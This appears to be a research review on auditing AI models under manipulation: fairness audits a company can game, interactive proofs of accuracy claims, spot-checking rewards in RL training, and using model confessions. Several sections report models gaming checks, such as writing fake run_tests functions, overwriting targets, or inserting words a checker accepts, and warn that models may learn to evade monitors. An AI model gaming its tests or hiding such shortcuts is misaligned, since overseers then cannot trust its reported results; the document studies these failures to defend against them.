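A company can replace its model the day after a regulator has tested it. The company can also work out which questions come from the regulator and have the model answer those differently. Ajarra and Basu (2026) note in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that laws such as New York City's Local Law 144 already require bias audits of automated decision systems.

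Most research on these audits considers a model that accepts or rejects people from two groups. The usual fairness measure is the demographic parity gap,

μ = P(accepted | group 1) − P(accepted | group 0)

A lender that approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other has a gap of 20 percentage points. The auditor can measure this gap without knowing which decisions were right, so it can't misjudge an answer. The audit is difficult because the auditor can ask only a small number of questions and the company can respond to them.

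### Questions that pin down the gap

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers an auditor who knows what kind of model the company uses, for example a linear classifier, but not which one. After the audit, the company may switch to any other model of that kind that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. The answers must match because the auditor could ask the questions again.

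An audit that asks about a set of people *S* and reports an estimate *μ̂* is ε-manipulation-proof if

max |μ(*h*) − *μ̂*| ≤ ε

where the maximum covers every model *h* of the known kind that agrees with the company's answers on *S*.

Suppose 1,000 people in group 1 apply for a loan, and every model the company might use rejects all of group 0. The gap is then the approval rate in group 1. If the model is a cut-off on credit score, the auditor can rank the group 1 applicants from highest score to lowest and ask whether the model approves the 500th. If it does, it approves at least 500 people, so the auditor next asks about the 750th, and so on. After four questions, the possible approval rates span about six percentage points, so the midpoint is within about three points of the true rate. It stays that close if the company switches to another cut-off that gives the same four answers.

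Now suppose the company can use any model. A random sample of 100 applicants still estimates the current approval rate with a standard error of at most five points. But after the audit the company can approve or reject the other 900 as it likes, so the rate can end up anywhere in a range of 90 points. To narrow the range to ten points, the auditor would have to ask about 900 applicants.

Yan and Zhang define the number of questions needed in the worst case as a game between the auditor and an opponent who chooses the answers. If *V* is the set of models still possible, then

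Cost(*V*) = 0 if the gaps of the models in *V* differ by at most 2ε

Cost(*V*) = 1 + minₓ maxᵧ Cost(*V*[*x*, *y*]) otherwise

where *V*[*x*, *y*] contains the models in *V* that give answer *y* to question *x*. The auditor always picks the question whose worst answer leaves the cheapest remaining audit. With ε at five points, the cost in the cut-off example is four. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic procedure has a better worst case, and that the cost is at most of the order of ln|*H*|/ε², where |*H*| is the number of models the company could use.

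The best questions are hard to compute. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient program that works for every set of models can even roughly approximate the minimum number of questions needed. Yan and Zhang's practical algorithm therefore starts by guessing the company's model. It then chooses questions such that, if every answer matches the guess, all the remaining models have nearly the same gap. When an answer doesn't match, the algorithm uses it to make a new guess. It needs more questions than the minimum by a factor that grows only with the logarithms of the numbers of models and inputs, but it has to train models repeatedly.

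### Models that can fit any answers

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that choosing questions cleverly brings no advantage if the company's model could be anything. After the audit, the possible gaps span a range of

2 − (share of group 1 in *S* + share of group 0 in *S*)

The range starts at 2 because the gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Asking about 10% of each group reduces the range only to 1.8. Asking about someone in a small group reduces it more than asking about someone in a large group, but it doesn't matter whom the auditor picks within a group. The same is true for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of model the company uses, since any model is then possible.

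Real models can't fit every possible set of answers, so Godinot and colleagues also studied a toy model that memorises decisions for some of 1,000 people and rejects the rest. When it could memorise 500 decisions, even the best 300 questions left a range of about 1. When it could memorise more than 700 decisions, the best 100 questions did no better than 100 random ones.

Large models can often fit their training data perfectly and still be accurate on other data. A company could therefore train such a model to give acceptable answers on the audit set and pursue some other objective on all other inputs.

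The researchers then tested 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees on three small datasets, with random audits covering a tenth of the data. The range of possible gaps grew with a model's capacity, measured by how well it could fit random labels, and the range came close to 2 on two of the datasets. On the two larger datasets, the configurations that predicted best had low capacity and allowed only a small range of gaps. But a company that chose a harder-to-audit configuration usually lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Language models have far more capacity than any of these models, so the impossibility result is probably a better guide to them than these experiments are. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the ability to ask questions, such as access to the model itself or a certificate the company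 must supply.

### How far the gap can widen after the audit

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company could widen the gap even after the best-chosen audit. It can do so by accepting people it used to reject in the favoured group, or rejecting people it used to accept in the other. Let *N* be the number of such people, *B* the number of people the auditor can check and *s*ₘₐₓ the size of the larger group. A company with an unrestricted choice of models can then widen the gap by at least

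max{(*N* − *B*)/*s*ₘₐₓ, 0}

Each check blocks at most one of the *N* changes, and each unblocked change widens the gap by at least 1/*s*ₘₐₓ. The bound is exact when the groups are the same size. In the researchers' example, a model accepts four of six people in one group and two of six in the other. The company doubles the gap from one third to two thirds by changing two decisions outside the audit set.

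If two groups of 5,000 people have acceptance rates of 60% and 40%, the company could widen the gap by changing 2,000 decisions in each group, so *N* is 4,000. After 400 checks, the company can still widen the gap by 72 points, from 20 to 92. The bound reaches zero only at 4,000 checks, or 40% of the 10,000 people.

Here the choice of people matters, which is consistent with the 2024 theorem because the theorem counts movement of the gap in both directions. Checking a person whom the model accepted in the favoured group stops the company from narrowing the gap but not from widening it. An auditor who cares only about widening would rather check decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, but has to know the model's answers in advance to find them.

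Choosing these people also makes the audit useless as a measurement. Everyone checked in the favoured group would be a rejection and everyone checked in the other an acceptance, so the sample would show a gap of 100 points in the wrong direction. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor whose sample must show a gap close to the true one. If the auditor checks equal numbers from two groups of size *s*, the company can widen the gap by at least

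(*N* − *B*(1 + *t*)/2)/*s*

where *t* is the true gap plus the allowed error. The table applies the bounds to the example, with an allowed error of five points.

| How the auditor chooses 400 people | Checks that block a widening | Possible widening |
|---|---|---|
| Only decisions that could widen the gap | 400 | 72.0 points |
| 200 per group, gap of about the right size in either direction | 250 | 75.0 points |
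| 200 per group, gap of about the right size and direction | 170 | 76.6 points |
| At random | 160 on average | 76.8 points |

The second row follows their formula, which ignores the direction of the gap and so allows a sample that makes the wrong group look favoured. When the sample must also show the right direction, careful selection is hardly better than random selection. All four rows are close to the maximum of 80 points because the 9,600 people outside the audit set matter much more than the choice of the 400 in it.

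With real models, the company had much less room to increase bias than the theoretical bounds allow. Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regression or neural network that still matched the audit answers, using three datasets about students, credit and reoffending. On the reoffending data, logistic regression left very little room for extra bias once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people, even if they were chosen at random. Favouring decisions near the model's cut-off worked better than random selection, especially for neural networks. However, this rule needs the model's confidence for everyone in the pool. An auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers doesn't have that information, and a dishonest company could misstate it.

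### Hiding the questions

In the audits described so far, the company answers truthfully. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that doesn't, and cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

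A company can hide a small excess in the gap between two groups with very few false answers. With 400 questions split evenly between the groups, each false answer moves the measured gap by half a point, so two are enough to hide one point. If the auditor already knows the true answers to five of the questions, and the company fails to recognise such a question 80% of the time, the auditor has only a 2% chance of catching either false answer.

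The proposed remedy is to make the company answer a much larger set of questions and commit to the answers. The auditor then reads a random 400 of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the company from learning which ones. By the researchers' formula, with a set of 2,000, 220 false answers give the company at least a 95% chance of passing while hiding the same excess. The auditor's chance of catching a lie rises to 37%.

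This overstates the protection, because 220 false answers are certain to be enough, but fewer could work. Based on ordinary sampling error, about 84 would probably be enough when acceptance rates are near 50%, which lowers the chance of detection to 16%. A company that accepted a 50% chance of passing would need only about ten, and the auditor would catch it no more often than before. In the researchers' calculations for three real datasets, hiding the questions often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but that chance stayed very low where the smaller group made up only 8% of the data.

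Ajarra and Basu give an algorithm that tolerates false answers without hiding the questions. They assume that the company falsifies each comparison with a probability below one half, but a company determined to pass has no reason to stay below that limit.

### Letting the company do most of the checking

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, use the company's resources without trusting it. In an interactive proof, a verifier with few resources questions a powerful prover that may be lying. Here the auditor is the verifier and the company is the prover. The simplest version works as follows:

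1. The company fixes its model and makes a claim, for example that 80% of the model's answers are correct.
2. The auditor draws inputs at random and sends them to the company.
3. The company runs the model on all of them, judges every answer and sends back the verdicts.
4. The auditor rejects the claim if the average of these verdicts is too far from 80%.
5. The auditor picks a few verdicts at random, judges those answers independently, and rejects the claim if any verdict was wrong.

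Without the last step, the auditor would have only the company's report on itself. As in an election audit, the company must commit to its verdicts before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

Suppose the model is right only 76% of the time. The auditor sends 10,000 inputs and requires the company to report at least 79% correct. Almost certainly, fewer than 7,700 answers are correct. If the company reports this honestly, it fails step 4. To reach 7,900, it has to mark at least 200 wrong answers as correct, which makes 2% of its verdicts false. If the auditor then checks 150 verdicts at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. Extra computing power doesn't help the company, because it can't predict the auditor's random choices. This property is called soundness: a false claim rarely passes, whatever the prover does.

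The table shows roughly how many answers each side has to judge as the difference to be detected shrinks.

| Claimed and true accuracy | Auditor working alone | Auditor with the company's help | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 76% | 1,200 | 150 | 10,000 |
| 80% and 78% | 4,500 | 300 | 40,000 |
| 80% and 79% | 18,000 | 600 | 160,000 |

Let *g* be the gap between the largest error the auditor must accept in the company's claim and the smallest error it must catch. Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor needs on the order of 1/*g* judgments and the company on the order of 1/*g*², and that no protocol of this kind can do fundamentally better. The saving disappears for some claims near 0% or 100%. For example, if a company claims that its model never fails, an auditor working alone needs only about 3/*g* checks by the rule of three, so the company's help adds little.

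The auditor also has to obtain the inputs. If they come from real users, the auditor must collect the whole sample of 10,000, even though it judges only 150 answers. The researchers prove that, for claims away from the extremes, no amount of interaction can reduce the sample below that order of magnitude. Synthetic inputs take less work because a public random value, such as a lottery result, can determine them, and the auditor generates only the ones it checks. Any number of auditors can then reuse the company's work.

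But the resulting certificate applies only to the synthetic population. This is a serious limitation for fairness measures, which compare rates within groups. Suppose no event's probability differs by more than one percentage point between the synthetic and real populations. The acceptance rate for a group that makes up 5% of the synthetic data could still be wrong by up to 20 percentage points.

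The proof also requires the company to settle on a model before the auditor chooses the inputs, and not to change it afterwards. It therefore protects against a false claim about one model, but not against the switch that Yan and Zhang worried about. The company needs a new certificate each time it updates the model. Couteau and colleagues think one of the most important next steps is to link their proofs to research on such switches.

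Another problem is that a company and an auditor may honestly disagree about whether an answer is correct. For these cases, the researchers replace the full list of verdicts with a series of totals. The company states how many answers in the sample are correct, then gives a separate count for each half. The auditor checks that the counts add up, picks a half at random and repeats the process on that half until one answer is left to judge. If the company claims that six of eight answers are correct when only four are, each run has at least a 2/8 chance of ending on a false verdict, however the company divides the excess. The auditor does many runs and rejects the claim only if mismatches are too frequent.

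This works only if *g* is more than twice the average disagreement between the company and the auditor. If they disagree on 1% of answers, the auditor can't reliably detect differences of two percentage points or less. The protocol doesn't test how often they disagree, and it certifies the average of the company's verdicts, not the auditor's.

The verifier in these proofs is limited only in how many answers it can judge. Extra checks can make up for an auditor's random oversights but not for predictable ones. A company that knew which wrong answers the auditor would accept could give only those wrong answers and pass every time.

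## Checking a few rewards during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the checker's verdicts change the model directly, whereas a company chooses whether to switch models after an audit. The model attempts each task several times, a checker scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and coding, the checker is usually a quick automatic test, such as whether a program gives the right output on a few examples. If the test accepts a wrong answer, the model learns to give more answers like it.

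A false pass is an answer that passes the quick test without solving the task. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who also has a strong verifier, such as a much longer list of tests, which detects false passes but takes too much compute to run on every answer. The developer has to decide which passes to check and what reward to give a false pass that the strong verifier detects.

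### What the training record can't reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method can reliably detect false passes from the training record alone. Suppose that every accepted answer is correct in one case, and some accepted answers are wrong in another. If the test used for rewards returns the same verdicts in both cases, the model gets the same updates and writes the same answers. The two training records are then identical, so any method that reports false passes in the second case also reports them in the first, where there are none. The developer therefore needs some outside information about which answers are correct, even though searching the training record would take less work.

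In one experiment, a small language model had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. A quick test covered only the last two digits of the answer, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the test accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then repeated the training, checked each accepted answer with a probability of 25%, and used the results to correct the updates. The model then got 95.2% of answers right, compared with 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer.

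False passes can also lead to more false passes, because training strengthens whatever the model already does that earns a reward. In a simpler simulation by Moya and colleagues, when 10% of the accepted answers at the start were wrong, correctness rose throughout. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when half were wrong, it fell from the beginning. Early checks may therefore help more than later ones.

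### Why a lone false pass gains the most

Li and colleagues study group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that compares several answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is

*A* = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage gives a stronger push. If *k* of *K* answers pass and the rest all receive the same failure reward, each pass has an advantage of

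√((*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*) / (*K* × *k*))

With 16 answers to a problem, a passing answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it, is 3.75 if it is the only one that passes, 1.7 if four pass, 0.6 if twelve pass and zero if all 16 pass. Strongly reinforcing a rare pass makes sense when the model has just solved a hard problem for the first time. But training reinforces an answer just as strongly when it passes by cheating on a problem the model can't solve.

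The developer should therefore check the groups with the fewest passes first. Li and colleagues' rule works as follows:

1. The cheap test scores every answer in the batch.
2. The developer sets the budget as a fraction of all the passes, for example a third.
3. The developer sorts the groups by their number of passes, leaving out those with none.
4. The strong verifier checks every pass in the first group, then every pass in the next, for as long as whole groups fit within the budget.
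5. It checks the first group that doesn't fit with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by that group's number of passes.

Suppose four groups have 1, 3, 8 and 12 passes, and the budget is 8 checks. The strong verifier checks the first two groups, which takes four checks. It then checks the group of eight with probability one half and does not check the group of twelve.

If all the passes in a group are false, each check corrects one false pass, so a check in a one-pass group corrects nearly seven times as much advantage as a check in a twelve-pass group. Groups with few passes also tend to have a larger share of false passes. In the first five steps of one experiment, 55–63% of the passes checked under this rule were false, compared with 44–46% when the researchers chose groups at random.

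Li and colleagues prove that their order leaves the least total advantage on false passes of any rule that chooses whole groups by their number of passes and gives every caught false pass the same reward. The proof assumes that the value of a check never rises with the number of passes. On samples of answers from both of their experiments, the order matched the best such rule or came extremely close.

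### A penalty that pushes back

If all the passes in a group are caught as false, giving them the ordinary failure reward leaves every answer with the same reward and an advantage of zero. Training then stops reinforcing the false passes but doesn't discourage them. To discourage them, the reward has to be lower than that of an honest failure. If a pass earns *a* and a failure earns *b*, Li and colleagues give a caught false pass 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below *b* as *a* is above it.

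In their coding experiment, *a* was 3.5 and *b* was 0.5. The table shows the advantages in a group with four false passes and twelve failures.

| Reward for each false pass | Advantage of a false pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no check) | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 (ordinary failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reversing penalty) | −1.7 | +0.6 |

Even with the reversing penalty, cheating earns more on average than failing honestly if only a random third of passes are checked. A false pass earns 3.5 when unchecked and −2.5 when checked, which averages 1.5, while an honest failure earns 0.5. With this penalty, random checks deter cheating only if they cover more than half of all passes.

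Raising the penalty to lower the threshold works less well here than it would for a tax authority, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 answers, no advantage can fall below −3.75, however large the penalty. A heavier penalty therefore barely increases the push against false passes in the checked groups, and false passes still earn a reward in the unchecked groups. Li and colleagues tried a penalty of −11.5 while checking each group with a probability of 40%. This made the average reward for a false pass −2.5, well below that of an honest failure, yet neither of two training runs suppressed false passes.

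A lighter penalty can also suppress false passes if the checks go to the right groups. In one run of the fewest-passes rule, a penalty of −0.25 was enough.

### Results in two training environments

In the first environment, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved programming problems from LeetCode. The grader ran a function called run_tests, and the model had learned to write its own version, which approved its code. The strong verifier was each problem's real set of tests.

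The second was *Countdown-Code* (2026), an arithmetic game built to study false passes. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it writes both the solution and the test. Qwen2.5-3B had learned to replace the target with its expression's result. The strong verifier compared the expression with the original numbers and target.

Li and colleagues started both models at a point where about a quarter of their answers were false passes, then trained them for 40 more steps. They fixed the main measure and the decision rule for each comparison before running it. The main comparisons had three runs each, with different random seeds, and many others had one. The strong verifier judged every answer for measurement, but training used only the verdicts within the budget.

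The table gives the LeetCode results. Ranges cover three or more runs, and single figures come from one.

| Which passes the strong verifier checked | Reward for a caught false pass | False passes in the last ten steps | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none caught | 53% | 0 |
| A third, chosen one by one at random | −2.5 | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| A third, in random whole groups | −2.5 | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
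| A third, groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Eight random groups per step | 0.5 | 42% | 4,069 |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes per step | 0.5 | 46% | 3,348 |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes per step | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1,779 |
| All | 0.5 | 1–21% | 5,161 in one run |
| All | −2.5 | 0% | not given |

With the reversing penalty, checking the groups with the fewest passes removed nearly all false passes within about ten steps. It also needed about half as many checks as random selection, because the budget was a fraction of the passes and the number of passes fell as cheating disappeared. With the ordinary failure reward, choosing the groups with the fewest passes did no better than choosing at random. In the single Countdown-Code run with random groups, 50% of answers were false passes at the end, compared with 0.1% when choosing the groups with the fewest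 passes.

The LeetCode model solved about as many problems under either rule, so it would otherwise have failed most of the problems it falsely passed. In Countdown-Code, the fewest-passes rule also raised accuracy on new problems by 5.3 percentage points.

Checking every pass with the ordinary failure reward still left some false passes, probably because many correct answers also contained a fake testing function. The strong verifier accepted these answers because their code solved the problem, so training kept rewarding the inclusion of the fake function. In the last ten steps, 84–95% of all answers included such a function under random group checks, compared with at most 0.4% under the fewest-passes rule.

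Counting false passes can therefore understate the problem, especially when an evaluator samples mostly easy tasks. On the easiest third of a set of new problems, the models trained with random group checks tried to cheat by writing their own tests 99% of the time, but only 2% of their answers were false passes, because the code was usually right anyway. On the hardest third, 32% were false passes.

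### When the budget is too small or the checks start too late

With a budget of 10% of the passes, the fewest-passes rule failed in both LeetCode runs, which ended with 40% and 45% false passes. With 20%, it succeeded in both. At 10%, the corrections in the few checked groups were too weak to outweigh the rewards for false passes in the unchecked groups. When the researchers multiplied the effect of each checked group on the advantages by 3.1, a 10% budget was enough in the one run they tried. That run used 456 checks. One of the failed runs used 801, because persistent cheating kept its number of passes, and therefore its budget, high.

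A calculation at the start of training predicted most of these outcomes. Li and colleagues added up the advantage that each selection rule would leave on false passes, and took a negative total to mean that training would suppress false passes. This prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it beforehand. But a more negative total didn't always mean a better result. A more elaborate rule made the total more negative by checking only part of each group, but it did worse in training than the simple rule.

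The target model's answers determine how many passes each group has, so the model can influence which groups the strong verifier checks. Li and colleagues saw this in the runs with the ordinary failure reward. The share of false passes in groups with at least twelve passes rose from about half to over 80%, and the eight groups with the fewest passes then held no more false passes than random groups did. This doesn't require planning by the model. As a way of cheating becomes more common, more answers to each prompt use it, so their groups get more passes and lower priority for checking.

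Training also reinforces a false pass less in a large group, which limits the damage. But if all 16 answers to a prompt cheat, GRPO can't correct them. They all have the same reward before the check and the same lower reward after it, so every advantage is zero, however large the penalty is.

That may be one reason a late start makes the problem harder. In the successful runs with a 20% budget, checking began after 80 steps of training. In one experiment where it began after 120 steps, the same rule and budget still left 31% false passes.

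### Measuring the training signal or changing the model

As Li and colleagues describe it, the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch* (Nazmus Sakib, Sadif Ahmed and Nafiu Rahman, 2026) uses nearly the opposite rule, directing checks towards groups with more passes. Sakib's team worked with fixed records of coding agents and didn't train a model. They used the rule to reduce the variance of an unbiased estimate of the advantages that the full set of tests would have produced.

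Only passes can be false, so checking can change more rewards in a group with many passes. Suppose a third of all passes are false, independently of each other. Before the division by the standard deviation, leaving a twelve-pass group unchecked adds about nine times as much squared error to the estimate as leaving a one-pass group unchecked. If every group takes the same effort to check, checking the twelve-pass group three times as often as the one-pass group gives the best estimate. Li and colleagues focus instead on how strongly each false pass affects the model, and a false pass has less effect in the twelve-pass group.

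The two aims conflict less if the developer pays for each answer checked. The twelve-pass group then costs twelve times as much to check as the one-pass group, and by the calculation the one-pass group is a slightly better choice even for estimation. When Li and colleagues looked for low-variance sampling rates in Countdown-Code, the rates they chose also fell as the number of passes rose.

They also tested whether unbiased corrections improve training. One method checked each pass with 28% probability and used inverse-probability weighting, so a caught false pass received a reward of −5.9 instead of −0.8. The other was the group correction from Sakib's team, which checks whole groups at random and divides the resulting change in advantages by the probability of a check. On average, both give the same update as checking every pass with the reversing penalty.

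In Countdown-Code, both methods reduced false passes to about 2% or less, but the models solved fewer new problems. Over three runs each, accuracy was 6–12 percentage points lower with the weighted rewards than with the fewest-passes rule, and 8–12 points lower with the group correction. Some answers were cut off at the length limit, but doubling the limit hardly changed these gaps.

Checking every pass gave an accuracy within about two points of the fewest-passes rule, which used 28% as many checks. The loss therefore came from the noise in the corrections or from how they distributed the checks. In one run, the group correction recovered most of the loss when it more often checked groups with few passes. Li and colleagues haven't identified which part of the randomness causes the loss.

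Being right on average helps less in training, because the model changes after every draw. A bad update affects the answers the model writes next, so later updates may not undo it. For the same reason, the bias of the fewest-passes rule matters less here than it would in an audit meant to measure a failure rate. (The group correction cost no detectable accuracy in LeetCode, but accuracy there hardly changed even when half the answers were false passes.)

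The weighted rewards also work badly with the division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has four false passes and four failures, and the strong verifier checks and catches only one of the false passes. Its reward of −5.9 lowers the group's average, so the other three false passes still have an advantage of +0.6, compared with +0.2 for the failures. The method left 19% false passes in one run with this division, compared with 0.8% without it.

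Better selection could still greatly reduce the number of checks. A rule that used the correct verdicts to decide which groups to check matched the fewest-passes rule with 648 checks instead of 1,403, mainly by skipping groups that needed no correction. Developers don't have those verdicts in advance, but predicting them well might achieve part of this reduction.

### If the strong verifier has blind spots

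All these results assume that the strong verifier is reliable. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic, which a program can check exactly, but much less so when the strong verifier is another language model or a person whom the target could learn to persuade. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a strong verifier with blind spots would push the model towards those blind spots.

In the earlier group of four false passes and twelve failures, suppose the strong verifier recognises only two of the false passes. Under the advantage formula, those two now get −1.9, while the advantage of the two missed ones rises from +1.7 to +1.9. If the missed answers have something in common, training teaches the model to cheat in a way the strong verifier can't detect. The measured rate of false passes would fall towards zero even if the true rate didn't. Moya and colleagues' argument about the cheap test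 would then apply to the strong verifier too.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what training does with a predictable fault. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a perfect checker to which they added one fault at a time. Random mistakes only slowed learning, but faults that accepted the same kinds of wrong answer every time did lasting damage:

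- When the checker accepted answers that were close to the right number, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and the models stopped improving.
- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of otherwise ordinary solutions, and accuracy levelled off.
- When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models wrote code and made up its output. Accuracy fell almost to zero.

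A checker's error rate before training didn't predict how much damage it did. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right number is a smaller fault than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results. For the word-based faults, the damage depended on how often the model already used the phrase and whether answers containing it tended to be right. A rare phrase that appeared mostly in wrong answers usually disappeared on its own.

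Egashira and colleagues also tried using the perfect checker for every answer in one step out of ten. With these checks, the models that had levelled off mostly recovered, but the collapse came only slightly later. Using the perfect checker in every second step prevented the collapse. In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, much as the LeetCode model wrote its own tests even when its code was right.

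*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also compares faulty checkers with an exact one. Training with a checker that erred towards accepting outputs lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment, significantly in most. A second lenient checker of a different design lowered it more.

Ordinary gaps in a set of tests may be less dangerous. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models for 400 steps on tasks with about three tests each, and again on the same tasks with about 105 different tests each. In the main comparison, the models trained with more tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new tasks, and the results rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The share of rewarded answers that were false passes did not grow during training in any of the three model families.

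The difference is probably due to how many tasks a trick works on. A false pass in Zhang's experiment was usually an honest attempt with a bug that the task's tests missed, so it brought no reward on other tasks. A fake testing function or a magic word works on every task, and training can reinforce it each time. But the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find general tricks that these didn't.

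Because the gaps in the tests were tied to particular tasks, Zhang could predict which tasks would reward wrong answers. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers to each task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with higher counts tended to reward more of these false passes during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could use the counts to decide which tasks need better tests, though the counts would miss any trick the model learned later.

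Zhang's results also show that a strong verifier can reject good answers. In the main experiment, only about half of the answers that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones were verifiably wrong. Such mistakes would be harmful under the fewest-passes rule, which starts with problems where only one answer passed. If one answer in 16 solves a hard problem and the strong verifier wrongly rejects it, the reversing penalty changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75, and the model learns to avoid the only correct answer it found. The strong verifier therefore needs to be reliable on the hardest problems, where a weak checker is most likely to be wrong.

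A model may also learn to hide what it is doing. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which introduced the LeetCode environment, warns that penalising whatever a monitor detects could lead to evasive behaviour. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether cheating would return in a form that the checks miss, because their runs lasted only 40 steps and used strong verifiers that these models showed no sign of fooling.

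## Using the model's own reports to decide what to check

When a model cheats to pass a test, its reasoning has often mentioned the problem first. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models small coding tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification, so a correct program could not pass them all. The models cheated in 467 of 840 attempts, by editing the tests or by writing code that broke the specification. In 97% of those cases, the model's reasoning had mentioned the conflict. An evaluator who could get models to report such cases would know which outputs to check.

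A model can report on itself through a confidence score, a critique of its answer or an admission that it broke an instruction. Confidence scores take the least work to collect, but if the model is overconfident, they can be a worse guide to what to check than random sampling, as sometimes happened in active testing. They are also a poor way to find deliberate shortcuts, since a model that rewrites a program to satisfy a faulty test can be certain that the program will pass.

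### Flaws that models detect but don't point out

A checker can use a model's critiques to decide which outputs to read and where to look within each one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries, including their own. People found about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without them.

The same models could detect some flaws without being able to explain them. For each answer, a model estimated the probability that the answer contained a flaw and separately wrote a critique naming one. To compare the two, the researchers had the model write two answers to the same question, then kept either the answer with the lower flaw probability or the one whose critique people considered less serious. If choosing by flaw probability gives better answers than choosing by critique, the model can detect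 problems that it doesn't put into words.

This was the case for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and a reading test. For summaries, the gap was about the same in small and large models. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is withholding something. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might predict a flaw because the writing style is typical of a careless author, without having found one.

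The flaw probability alone is enough to choose which outputs to inspect. But whoever inspects them must then find any flaw without help, which a weak checker may be unable to do.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested using critiques to choose which answers in ChatGPT's training data to check again. They had a critic model look for problems in answers that one reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing critiques found such a problem only 6% of the time.

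The fourfold difference combines two effects, because the critic both chose the answers and showed the reviewer what to look for. A separate result gives clearer evidence about selection. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques scored high for quality, reviewers were more likely to catch a problem and the critiques contained fewer invented problems. Invented problems were still common. Teams of a person and a critic reported fewer of them than the critic alone but more than people working alone.

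Later work suggests that what a critic can see matters more than its ability. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three models check claims with and without the source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left alone, so a checker that guesses scores 50%. The models scored 57–59% without the documents and 78–80% with them. The best checker without the documents did worse than the worst one with them, although the models' prices differed at least tenfold. A model that reports on its own work usually has the relevant material already, which gives it an advantage over an outside critic that sees only the answer.

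### A second output rewarded only for honesty

A model has little reason to admit a shortcut if the admission lowers its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that cost:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward model scores the answer.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession. This is a report that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
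3. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
4. Training applies that score to the confession alone, so an admission neither raises nor lowers the reward for the answer.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on new tasks designed to make it cheat, invent facts, break instructions or scheme. Averaged over these tests, the model broke an instruction and did not confess it 4.4% of the time.

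The reward model has no answer key, so it could reward a convincing lie. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually still earn more reward. If the reward model accepts a false denial half the time, an honest admission earns more on average as long as the reward model accepts it more often than that. This is likely, because the admission identifies a single fault that is easy to verify, whereas a hard task may offer no honest way to earn the main reward.

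An experiment with a weak reward model supports this. In one task, the target had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The reward model was bad at counting, and the target learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the reward model caught fewer of these failures in the answers. The same reward model scored the confessions, yet the share of failures that the target confessed rose to nearly 100%.

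The argument works well for word counts, because anyone can verify the failure once the model has pointed it out. It is weaker for faults that the reward model almost never detects. If a false denial passes 95% of the time, an honest admission has to pass even more often to be worth making. Training therefore gives the model the least incentive to admit the faults that an evaluator with a weak checker most needs to know about.

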